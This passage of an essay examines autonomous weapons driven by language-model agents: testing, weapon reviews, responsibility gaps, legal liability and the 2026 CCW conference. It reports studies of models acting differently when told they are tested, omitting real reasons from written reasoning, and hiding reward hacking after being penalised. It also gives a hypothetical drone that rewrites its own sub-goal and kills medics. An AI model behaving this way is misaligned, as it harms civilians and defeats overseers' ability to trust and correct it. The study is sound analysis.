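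Li and colleagues used three AI models as judges, all of which were also among the models they tested. When checked against human experts on 27 scenarios, the judges were wrong in about 7 to 15 per cent of cases. That is roughly as often as the best models broke the law, so the ranking at the top is uncertain. But the gap between 92 and 31 per cent is much too large for the judges' mistakes to explain.

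A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of the time he added one sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing. The chance of success mattered most to 17 of the 20 models without the added sentence, while civilian casualties mattered most to 12 with it.

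Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and deciding whether to start a war is very different from identifying a truck. But the result is a problem for weapons testing, because a firing range offers many clues that a trial is under way. Testers would have to make some trials indistinguishable from real missions and check whether the weapon behaves the same way in both.

### Capable half the time

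Many people judge the progress of AI agents by their *time horizon*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, defines this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability. Most of METR's tasks come from software work. The 50 per cent horizon, at which the agent fails half the time, gets the most attention.

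The horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR's first estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of task length. Extending the curve through those two points to 99 per cent would give a horizon of about seven seconds.

The seven-second figure can't be taken literally because it lies far outside the data. Even the 80 per cent figure is less certain than it seems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes, length hardly affects difficulty for AI. A small improvement in a system could therefore move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30.

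Later models have much longer time horizons, but the estimates are also less certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a measure with a 50 per cent bar does not address reliability at all, and notes that the time horizon at 80 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, released after Opus 4.6, is much lower. He wants results at 95 or 99 per cent, which is closer to what a weapon would need.

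Tasks with clear right answers may also overstate what agents can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) reports METR's latest tests, which included longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on some abilities was still exponential, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's figures to argue that the length of real research tasks the company's agents can complete with 80 per cent success has grown much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

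The river order depends heavily on judgement and has no answer key. The tests show that an agent's most impressive result is a poor guide to its reliability, but none of them concerns weapons, so they cannot measure how often the drones would err. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

### Copies that fail together

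An average failure rate also leaves out how failures cluster. In a 2016 report on the operational risks of autonomous weapons, Paul Scharre pointed out that soldiers tend to make different mistakes at different times, while identical machines in the same situation will probably make the same one. A soldier who misreads a signal may kill a few people before somebody stops him, but a flaw in shared software, like the Patriot's overly broad criteria for identifying hostile missiles, is present in every unit at once.

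Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones at a time, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking a wrong target. On average one drone fails per launch, whether or not the failures are connected. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more drones fail in the same launch is about one in 9 million. But if all the drones share a flaw that only certain conditions trigger, then on average 999 launches out of 1,000 go perfectly, and in the other one all 1,000 drones attack wrong targets. Independent failures would appear within the first few launches, but hundreds of launches could go perfectly without revealing the shared flaw.

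Connected machines can also fail in ways that no single machine would. UNIDIR applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on industrial accidents to autonomous weapons. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and *tightly coupled*, meaning that a change in one part immediately affects another. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators disbelieved some instrument readings because they didn't fit their idea of how the plant worked. In financial markets, trading programs have reacted to one another and caused crashes within minutes.

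At the river, one drone might detect a truck poorly through dust and mark it as military. A second drone, which shares its data, would use that mark as evidence and lower its own threshold for doing the same. The first drone would then use the second's report as confirmation. The commander would see two matching reports that were both based on the first drone's poor view of the truck.

UNIDIR warns that backup systems, though a natural remedy, can also cause accidents because they add parts that may interact unexpectedly and encourage people to take more risks. Two different programs from two suppliers would be less likely to share a flaw, but engineers would have to test them together as well as separately. A simpler precaution is to send one drone first and wait, provided the army can still stop the others.

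Some organisations, such as aircraft-carrier crews and air traffic controllers, handle dangerous technology with few accidents. Researchers credit their training, discipline and constant attention to small failures. UNIDIR doubts that this is enough for weapons that operate largely outside human supervision, because the methods depend on people noticing trouble early. Safety also competes with other military aims. A commander may want radio silence to achieve surprise, even though it prevents anyone from monitoring the weapon. The commander also may not want the weapon to be so predictable that the enemy can counter it.

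### What a weapon review can approve

A *weapon review* is the legal check a state makes before it adopts a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether using the weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party, but its own directive requires a legal review. UNIDIR notes that some governments think such national procedures can also deal with autonomous weapons.

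Reviewers under Article 36 ask whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, whether users can aim it at a specific military objective, and whether its expected use would break any other rule. For a rifle, they can answer mostly from the design, since the soldier will choose the targets. An autonomous weapon selects targets itself, so reviewers can't judge its expected use without evidence of how it selects them, which makes the legal question partly statistical. Article 36 sets no acceptable failure rate, prescribes no method and does not require states to publish the results.

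Approval applies only to the version that the engineers tested. If the maker releases a new version every month and each needs 3,000 clean trials, the testers must complete about 100 a day to keep the approval current. They could reuse some earlier results if a change was small and affected only the radio, for example, but it is hard to know whether a change to a language model is small. The compression that Li and colleagues tested was meant only to reduce the computing resources the models needed, but it removed most of the weakest model's legal compliance. A reviewer who approved the full-size version would have learned little about how the compressed version on the drone would behave.

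Learning in the field is harder still to review. An agent may keep the same trained parameters but store a note that trucks on the north road are usually military. Within days of legal approval, it could select targets that it would have rejected when the lawyers reviewed it. An army can prevent this by freezing the software and wiping the memory before each mission, but the agent would then also lose what it had learned about enemy decoys.

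Directive 3000.09 calls for quick reprogramming but can also require a new review after a substantial change, and these requirements can conflict. A sensible rule might let engineers quickly narrow what the weapon may attack but require new tests before they widen it. Narrowing can also have side effects, so it would still need a quick check.

### Certifying the weapon instead of the approver

Cummings thinks people debating meaningful human control put too much trust in the person who approves an attack. In Technology and Society, she proposes "meaningful human certification" of the system instead, and uses two attacks that went wrong to explain why.

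In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign in Yugoslavia, an American aircraft dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The bombs hit the coordinates they were given, but the CIA had supplied the wrong ones, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the error.

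In April 1994 the pilots of two American F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but a colleague on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighter pilots didn't know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors.

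The embassy was a fixed target that analysts had days to check. For such targets, Cummings thinks the most meaningful human decision is the final approval of the target, after which a guided missile can carry out the strike better than a tired pilot under fire. The helicopters were moving, and the pilots had little time to identify them. In 2019 she thought that machines were even worse than people at this kind of identification, and that humans therefore had to keep doing it for the time being.

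Under her proposal, senior people would certify that a target is legitimate and specify under what conditions. Engineers would separately have to prove, through rigorous testing, that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances, including when events change and when someone tries to hack it. She also wants to end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. She thinks armies would be obliged to use a machine if it ever proved better than people.

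The two cases support her doubts about human approval more clearly than they support certification. Testing the bombs more thoroughly would not have saved the embassy, because the bombs worked and the mistake was in the target. Only her first layer covers that mistake, and it relies on the same kind of human review that failed in 1999. The proposal is also an awkward fit for a reasoning weapon, because at the river the senior layer would approve a category and the software would decide which trucks belong to it.

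The main objection is that certification needs evidence nobody yet has. In Technology and Society, Cummings writes that neither military nor civilian engineers have solved this problem or know how to test such systems for possible errors. Showing that a machine is more reliable than people also requires an error rate for people. Suppose trained crews attack a wrong target in 2 per cent of engagements and the machine does so in 1 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, testers would need about 2,300 comparable engagements for the crews and as many for the machine. No army has published comparable data.

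The objection does not rule out certification for narrow uses. An army could collect evidence from 2,300 comparable engagements for a munition that attacks one type of radar in a desert. But for a weapon that accepts any order a commander can type, testers could not say which engagements would be comparable.

### How reliable is reliable enough

Perfection is the wrong standard. No test can demonstrate it, since 3/*n* never reaches zero, and the law asks soldiers only for feasible care.

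The average soldier is a more reasonable benchmark, and Arkin comes close to it when he argues that a robot need only outdo the troops it replaces. But a machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers overall might still be much worse at recognising the wounded, or might make all its mistakes within a few hours. An army also seldom has to choose between a machine and an average soldier.

A better standard is to compare the weapon with the best available alternative. Suppose the drones would hit a wrong target in 2 per cent of strikes, an artillery battery in 5 per cent, and a rested pilot with live video in 1 per cent. The army should use the pilot while the video link works. If jamming cuts the link, the drones are a better way to attack than the artillery. Holding fire is also an alternative, and the commander has to weigh the ammunition that would get across against the people a strike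 might kill. This standard fits the existing duty to choose feasible means that spare civilians. Its disadvantage is that whether a weapon meets it depends on the situation, so a laboratory cannot certify the weapon once and for all.

Supporters of existing law should be satisfied if tests of the current version of the weapon, in the conditions where commanders will use it, show errors no more frequent or severe than those of the alternatives. They would have to accept that a weapon without such results can be used only in the few settings where its mistakes can't hurt civilians.

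The ICRC's objection is about foreseeability, so a low failure rate would not be enough to answer it. If the crews in the simulator experiment described earlier predicted the drones' strikes correctly almost every time, and could tell beforehand when their predictions were likely to be wrong, the case for banning the weapon as unpredictable would be much weaker. No test result would satisfy people who think a machine should never take a life.

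Tests of the veto would be the most useful to those who want to build legal limits into the machine. If testers fed it 3,000 varied unlawful strikes and it blocked them all, they could say that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 strikes of that kind. They would also have to count the lawful strikes it blocks. Engineers might be able to prove that a simple fixed rule, such as a ban on the bridge's coordinates, is correct instead of sampling its behaviour, but they can't do this for a language model's reading of "excessive".

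Even a very low failure rate would not meet Davidovic's demand that a person's judgement help explain each strike. To check whether that demand is met, testers would have to study the commander and the drones together. They could change one thing the commander cares about, such as whether the bridge must survive, and see whether the strikes change accordingly.

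## Who answers for an unlawful killing

A weapon that attacks a wrong target once in 1,000 strikes will still kill the wrong people if an army uses it often enough. Some philosophers think nobody could fairly be held responsible for these wrongful deaths, because the machine's own behaviour produced them. They call this a *responsibility gap*.

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* in 2004. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. For an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who is responsible, because it specifies what the operator can expect. Someone who burns down a house with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

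Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records how easily it crosses each kind of terrain and then drives into a hole because of what it has learned. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer could not have known what it would learn. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so more careful engineering would not remove them.

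### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagines a robotic aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but they do not justify the killing. His argument has these steps:

1. People can fight a war justly only if someone can rightly answer for the deaths in it.
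2. The more a machine's decisions are its own, the less its programmers can predict or control them. At some point it becomes unfair to blame them, as it would be to blame parents for what their grown-up children do.
3. The commander's orders influence those decisions but do not determine them, so blaming the commander also becomes unfair.
4. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
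5. Therefore nobody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes, and it is wrong to send it to war.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible.

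He also accepts that a commander is responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, just as an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. His argument therefore applies only to machines that really choose their own targets, which excludes the radar-homing munition.

The fourth step depends on what counts as punishment. People could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it, but Sparrow thinks none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered. Its suffering would also have to matter to us, so that if it turned out to be innocent, we would feel we had wronged it and owed it something. A machine like that would be a moral person. Its destruction in battle would be as bad as a soldier's death, so an army would gain little by sending it instead of a soldier.

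Sparrow compares machines that fall short of this to child soldiers. Children can plan, choose whom to shoot and act too independently for their commanders to foresee or control what they do, but they do not understand enough to be held responsible or punished. This problem is separate from unreliability, since a child assassin might be a surer way to kill someone than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow expected machines to become this independent without becoming responsible for their actions, and to stay that way for the foreseeable future. Language-model agents fit his description much better than any weapon of 2007 did.

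Simpson and Müller reply that child soldiers leave no gap in responsibility. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and its leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible for their killings, as are his adult lieutenants. It is negligent to give a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it. This is a good reply when an army fields a machine that it knows to be unfit. It does not settle who is responsible when the machine has passed every reasonable test and then bombs the surrendering soldiers, because launching it may not have been negligent.

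### Whether a machine must be either an agent or a tool

Robillard argues in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017) that a weapon either is or is not a moral agent. If it is not, the people who built and used it are responsible for harm they should have foreseen and could have avoided. Harm nobody could have foreseen is a genuine accident, like any other equipment failure. If the weapon is a moral agent, it is itself responsible in proportion to its autonomy, and it may also have rights that people violate by making it fight. He develops the argument in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017).

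The second half of this dilemma does not work for a machine that reasons well without being a moral agent. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, calls such weapons "merely minimal agents", which can form beliefs, decide and act, at least in a functional sense, but cannot be morally responsible.

The first half of the argument holds. If the drone cannot bear responsibility, the people who should have foreseen the harm still do, however well the drone reasons. Robillard also claims that it makes no moral difference whether a decision procedure is carried out by software or by an office full of workers, but it does make a difference to blame. An employer could question and discipline a worker who proposed bombing an ambulance, but if software took the same step, there would be no such person to question or discipline. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) avoids this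 problem by treating the weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers made. That describes a munition with stored radar signatures well, but nobody who programmed a language-model agent decided what "stop" means at the river.

A reader who commented on Robillard's article added that even if somebody is always responsible in principle, the chain of designers, trainers and officers may be so long that nobody can work out who.

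### The commander who chose to launch

Himmelreich responds to Sparrow by distinguishing a particular harm from the risk of harm. He defines a person as controlling an outcome if there is an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if the person gave it, and in none of them if the person did not.

The commander at the river controls whether the people on the road face a risk from the drones, because they face it if the commander orders the launch and not otherwise. The commander does not control whether drone three hits a particular car, since a slightly different camera angle might have changed the result. The commander can therefore be responsible for the risk without having controlled the strike. Himmelreich limits this to commanders who could have chosen not to launch.

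This reply holds up well for reasoning weapons because it doesn't depend on how the software reaches its decisions. It leaves open how much blame the commander deserves, since Himmelreich deliberately sets aside what the commander knew. It also implies that two commanders who knowingly launch identical drones onto identical roads are responsible for the same risk, even if only one drone kills anybody. Himmelreich adds that being responsible can mean owing people an explanation, and perhaps an apology, without deserving blame. But a commander who doesn't know why the drone fired can explain only the decision to launch it, which is half of what Sparrow thinks the relatives are entitled to.

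Miller (2025) extends responsibility beyond the commander to politicians, designers, manufacturers and operators who knew that a weapon was unpredictable and helped to deploy it anyway. He would permit some unpredictable weapons under restrictions, such as a small warhead, a short range, no learning during the mission and no civilians nearby. Sharing responsibility is fairer than putting it all on one officer, but it also lets each person blame the others.

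### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths would be nobody's fault and argue that this can be fair. They compare a weapon to a bridge. A regulator decides how strong the bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers respect the weight limit. If the bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. But perhaps nobody is to blame if it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, because the money needed to make it stronger would have done more good elsewhere.

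On Simpson and Müller's account, governments would set the reliability that a weapon must reach, engineers would meet it, and commanders would use the weapon only in approved conditions. Anyone who failed in one of these tasks would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everybody did their part and the weapon still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame, though somebody might owe compensation. Simpson and Müller accept this outcome only if the weapon exposes civilians to less risk than human soldiers would and to as little as the technology permits. They compare the civilians to villagers below a new dam, who face a new risk that the dam will burst but are less likely to drown than before.

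This is the most direct answer to Sparrow, because it challenges his first step. However, Simpson and Müller suggest that the scheme suits only machines whose ends the programmers have fixed. People who deploy a machine that can choose its own ends would be responsible for its unjust killings, as Kony is. The drones at the river fall between these cases. The commander sets the goal, but the agent sets the sub-goals and can change them, so it is unclear which rule applies.

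The scheme also needs a known failure rate, which testers cannot yet establish for a weapon that accepts open-ended orders. Even with a set limit, one death would not show that the weapon was substandard. Suppose a government tolerates one wrongful strike in 100, and investigators find six in 300 strikes. A weapon exactly at the limit would average three in 300, but would produce six or more about 8 per cent of the time. The regulators would also belong to the state that benefits from the weapon, while the people at risk live in another country and cannot vote in that state's elections.

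### An ambulance at the river

Suppose the commander launches the eight drones with the order to stop ammunition trucks and avoid harm to civilians, and supervises them on the loop. After ten minutes, drone three has found no truck it can safely strike. An ambulance passes the queue and heads for the bridge. It rides low and came from a yard where trucks loaded ammunition that morning. The agent changes its sub-goal from striking ammunition trucks to striking any vehicle that left the yard, and it fires. The ambulance was carrying no ammunition, and the strike kills two medics and their patient.

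Medical vehicles have special protection in law. They can lose it if an army uses them to move ammunition, but attackers must normally give a warning first, and the drone gave none. The families could look for an answer in several places:

| Route | Who could be liable | What someone must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crime | The commander, or rarely a programmer | An intention to attack the ambulance or, in some courts, a serious risk knowingly taken | No conviction, unless the accused ignored a clear warning |
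| Negligence under military law | The commander, staff officers or testers | That a careful person in the same post would have acted differently | Possible, and often only an administrative punishment |
| Command responsibility | The commander | That a subordinate committed a crime which the commander failed to prevent or punish | Fails, because a drone cannot commit a crime |
| State responsibility | The state that launched the drones | That the strike broke the state's obligations, such as taking feasible precautions | Probably succeeds, if another state brings the claim |
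| Product liability in the United States | The manufacturer | That a defect in the product caused the deaths | Probably fails because of military exceptions |
| War torts, a proposed system | The state | That the strike seriously violated the law of war and caused the deaths | Compensation, if states ever agree to the system |

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

A war crime normally requires a guilty state of mind as well as an unlawful act. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against medical transport. Its general rule requires intent and knowledge, and the court's judges have interpreted this to exclude people who merely took a risk. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, treated recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

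The commander intended to destroy ammunition trucks. Suppose test reports showed that the drones attacked a civilian vehicle in 5 per cent of strikes. The chance of at least one such attack in eight strikes is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent, which is too far from certainty to satisfy the stricter rule. A prosecutor might establish recklessness if the commander had read the reports and still sent the drones to a crowded bridge. In a campaign of 100 strikes the chance rises above 99 per cent, but expecting some mistakes in a long campaign is different from intending to attack civilians, and treating the two as the same would make nearly every air commander a criminal.

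Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) concludes that criminal law would rarely hold anyone responsible. A robot has no intentions, and international courts can try only natural persons. Programmers and manufacturers would seldom intend, or even foresee, the crime. The report accepts that someone who deliberately used a weapon to commit a crime could be guilty. One example would be a commander who worded the order so that the drones would attack ambulances.

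Human Rights Watch treats negligence mainly as a matter for civil suits, but many military codes also punish negligent killing and neglect of duty. In the ambulance case, negligence is the most realistic criminal charge. The prosecutor would have to prove, for instance, that a careful officer would have ruled out medical vehicles before launch, but not that the commander wanted anyone dead. The penalty and public condemnation would be lighter than for a war crime.

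Attacks that involve no autonomous weapons can also kill dozens of civilians without anyone going to prison. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Drake recounts in *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the aircraft had taken off early without its list of protected buildings. The coordinates led to an empty field, so the crew searched for a building that looked like the target. Officers at headquarters then approved the attack without checking their own list. The military gave 16 people administrative punishments and prosecuted none, because investigators found the attack unintentional and attributed it to a chain of errors.

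Drake calls the gunship semi-autonomous, but people chose the building, so the case shows that much of the gap exists because the law requires intent. Weapons that can reason could still widen that gap. The Kunduz investigators could ask each person what they had believed and whether they should have checked. If a drone's software searches for the target and misidentifies it, fewer people have made a choice that a court could examine.

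IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses the work of Neha Jain, a legal scholar who has examined whether existing doctrines could help when a weapon does something other than what its commander authorised.

### Why a drone is a poor subordinate

*Command responsibility* looks like a promising doctrine, because it makes commanders liable for crimes they did not order. A prosecutor must prove that:

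- the commander had effective control over the subordinates who committed the crime;
- the commander knew, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit it or had done so;
- the commander failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent it or punish them.

Command responsibility requires a crime by someone else, and a drone cannot commit one because it has no guilty state of mind. Spadaro adds in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that the doctrine requires a relationship between individuals, and that controlling a weapon differs from controlling a person. A commander's authority over soldiers works partly through training, discipline and the threat of punishment. None of these affects a drone, and when an engineer corrects its software, that is maintenance rather than punishment.

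Human Rights Watch argues that commanders would usually escape liability even if courts ignored these problems. They might lack the technical knowledge to foresee a particular crime, or be unable to stop it because the link had failed or the machine acted too fast. The doctrine could still apply to crimes by people working with the drones. If a staff officer launched the software because it was targeting ambulances, that officer would be a subordinate who had committed a crime, and the commander could be liable for failing to stop the officer.

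States could extend the doctrine of command responsibility to machines by dropping the requirement of an underlying crime. Commanders would then be criminally liable for failing to prevent harm they had reason to expect. This would close much of the accountability gap, but it would treat officers who used drones more harshly than officers who carelessly used artillery, which would be hard to justify unless the drones' behavior were harder to foresee.

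### Making the state or the manufacturer pay

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that violates the law to pay compensation where the case demands it. The state can be held responsible even if no individual is found guilty. The ambulance's home state could argue that the other side failed to take feasible precautions, for example by not setting a fixed rule against striking vehicles marked with a red cross.

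The state that launched the drones might argue that it had made an honest and reasonable mistake. Because the software set the sub-goal, the dispute would be over whether it was reasonable to launch drones that could set their own sub-goals. Even a strong claim may bring no remedy, since international courts generally need both states' consent, families usually cannot sue a foreign state for its acts in war, and a government may drop their claim in a peace settlement.

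Suing the manufacturer is harder still, at least in the United States. Human Rights Watch lists several obstacles. The military is immune from suits over wartime combat, acts abroad and policy choices, which probably include its choice of weapons. Contractors are protected from civil claims over wartime acts, and also if they followed the government's specifications and did not mislead the military. Even without these protections, victims' families would have to show that a product had a defect when it may have worked as its designers intended.

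Software that interprets orders may weaken one of these defences. The Supreme Court's 1988 test protects contractors that follow "reasonably precise" specifications. A court could find a contract too vague if it requires software to understand plain-language orders but does not specify how to interpret "stop". The families would still gain little, because the protection for wartime acts would remain. Removing that protection, as Cummings recommends, would give manufacturers a stronger reason to find errors of interpretation before the army does.

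Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, proposed *war torts* in 2016. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Under her proposal, a state would be liable for serious violations of the law of war even when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She compares autonomous weapons to the industrial machinery that led courts to develop modern accident law. In 2022 she argued that states should also pay for civilian harm caused by lawful attacks.

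In the ambulance case, this would be the simplest route. The families would have to prove that the strike violated the law and killed their relatives, but they would not have to explain the software. Under the 2022 version, they would not need to prove the violation. The system would also cover deaths for which Simpson and Müller think nobody is to blame but somebody may owe compensation. Its greatest weakness is that states would have to create it and accept its judgments against themselves.

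Human Rights Watch objects that no-fault compensation is not accountability, because it neither condemns a guilty person nor deters others. The objection is fair about punishment, but large payments might deter a state from buying carelessly designed software, and people want more than punishment after a killing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate four responsibility gaps: there may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened, no official who answers to the public, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent the harm. Compensation does little to establish who is to blame, but a claims court with power to demand records could help explain what happened and make officials answer to the public.

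### The drone's written reasons as evidence

A language-model agent can record its reasons in words, which no earlier weapon could do. Drone three's log might contain the line "Vehicle left the ammunition yard and is riding low; treating as a valid target."

Such a log would be good evidence of what people knew. If the commander's screen showed the new sub-goal 40 seconds before the strike, and the commander read it and let the drone continue, a prosecutor would have much of the case for recklessness. Earlier logs could show that the drones had misjudged ambulances and that nobody acted on it.

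The log is weaker evidence of why the drone fired. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions that included hints, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average, so even a detailed log may omit the reason the drone fired.

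Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a related problem the same year without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then asked in a separate question whether the second was larger than the first. Some models answered yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each. GPT-4o mini showed this inconsistency on 13 per cent of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet on only 0.04 per cent when it reasoned at length first.

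Written reasoning is more informative when a model cannot solve the problem without it. METR reported in 2025 that when a hint was too complicated to use without working through it, models nearly always showed that work. A log might therefore accurately record a long calculation about fuel and routes but omit a simple association, such as a bias against vehicles of a certain colour. These studies did not test weapons, and they used models from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

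Training can also make logs less accurate. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat on a task, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A manufacturer that trained drones to produce lawful-sounding logs could unintentionally get the same result.

Investigators could get better evidence by rerunning the agent's decision. If the army had kept the camera footage, the messages, the agent's memory and the exact version of the software, investigators could run the decision 100 times, then change one fact and repeat the runs. If the drone fired in 90 runs with the record of the ammunition yard and in 5 runs without it, that record probably caused the strike, even if the log showed a different reason. Chupilkin found that models can answer differently when told that they are taking a test, so investigators would have to disguise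 the reruns as a real mission.

The army that launched the drones would normally hold all this material and could keep it secret or delete it. A duty to preserve it would help the families more than a better-written log would, and would also protect a commander who had been careful.

### Blaming the nearest person

If an inquiry cannot blame the machine, it may blame the nearest human operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but an operator can end up taking the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers.

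In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised how Uber managed safety. Prosecutors charged the driver and not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The case is typical in that the operator did make a mistake, and her mistake was easier to find than the earlier decisions that made it likely.

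The supervisor at the river would be in a similar position, because eight drones can send requests faster than one person can judge them. If drone three fired while the supervisor was still judging another drone's request, the record would show only that the supervisor did not object. Sparrow warned in 2007 that it would be unfair to make officers answer for machines they did not control. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, worries about the opposite danger, that commanders will use such systems as a pretext for giving up their responsibility for judgement. Both can happen after the same strike, if a general blames the software and an inquiry blames the supervisor.

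A senior officer or minister could protect junior staff by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the drones do. This resembles the Delft tracing condition, provided the person understands the weapon. Their consent removes some of the unfairness and gives them a reason to ask hard questions before launch. No court should convict somebody of a war crime merely for having volunteered, but the person could lose their post and owe the families a public explanation.

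Investigators should blame a supervisor only if the supervisor had information showing something was wrong, enough time to act on it, and a working way to stop the drone. If any of these was missing, they should investigate whoever was responsible for providing it. For the ambulance, that might be the officer who assigned one supervisor to eight drones, or the official who approved a screen that buried the new sub-goal among hundreds of other messages.

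## Which rules could bind such weapons and how compliance could be checked

No treaty limits how many drones one supervisor may watch, or requires an army to keep the records that investigators would need after an unlawful strike. Governments could set such rules in a new protocol to the CCW. At the convention's seventh review conference in November 2026, they had to decide whether to start negotiating one.

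### What the review conference decided

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the final document, governments agreed on a weaker plan, under which the treaty's expert group will spend two years drafting an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and how states should put it into practice. In 2028 the group will recommend whether members should adopt the text as a binding protocol.

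Participants settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The mandate still goes further than the previous one, from 2023, under which the group only put together elements for an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument remained possible, Anews reported. Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

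The competing proposals were far apart:

| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of members | 25 days in 2027 |
| Another proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting of members | 15 days a year |
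| Adopted | An instrument of undecided status | Report to the 2028 meeting of members | 10 days a year |

The group will therefore have 20 days over two years. The seven states had wanted more than that in 2027 alone. They argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements, instead of experts discussing them all again. The United States replied that states could update a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

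The American point about updating applies well to detailed technical rules, since a maker may replace an agent's software several times before a protocol enters into force. It applies less well to a rule such as "a person must choose each human target", which does not mention software and would not go out of date.

Around 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press, which relays Reuters. Three weeks earlier, on 29 October, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained.

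A majority can pass a resolution in the UN General Assembly, but it does not bind anyone. In the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a single objection can block a decision, and members have failed to agree even on a conference's agenda and rules of procedure.

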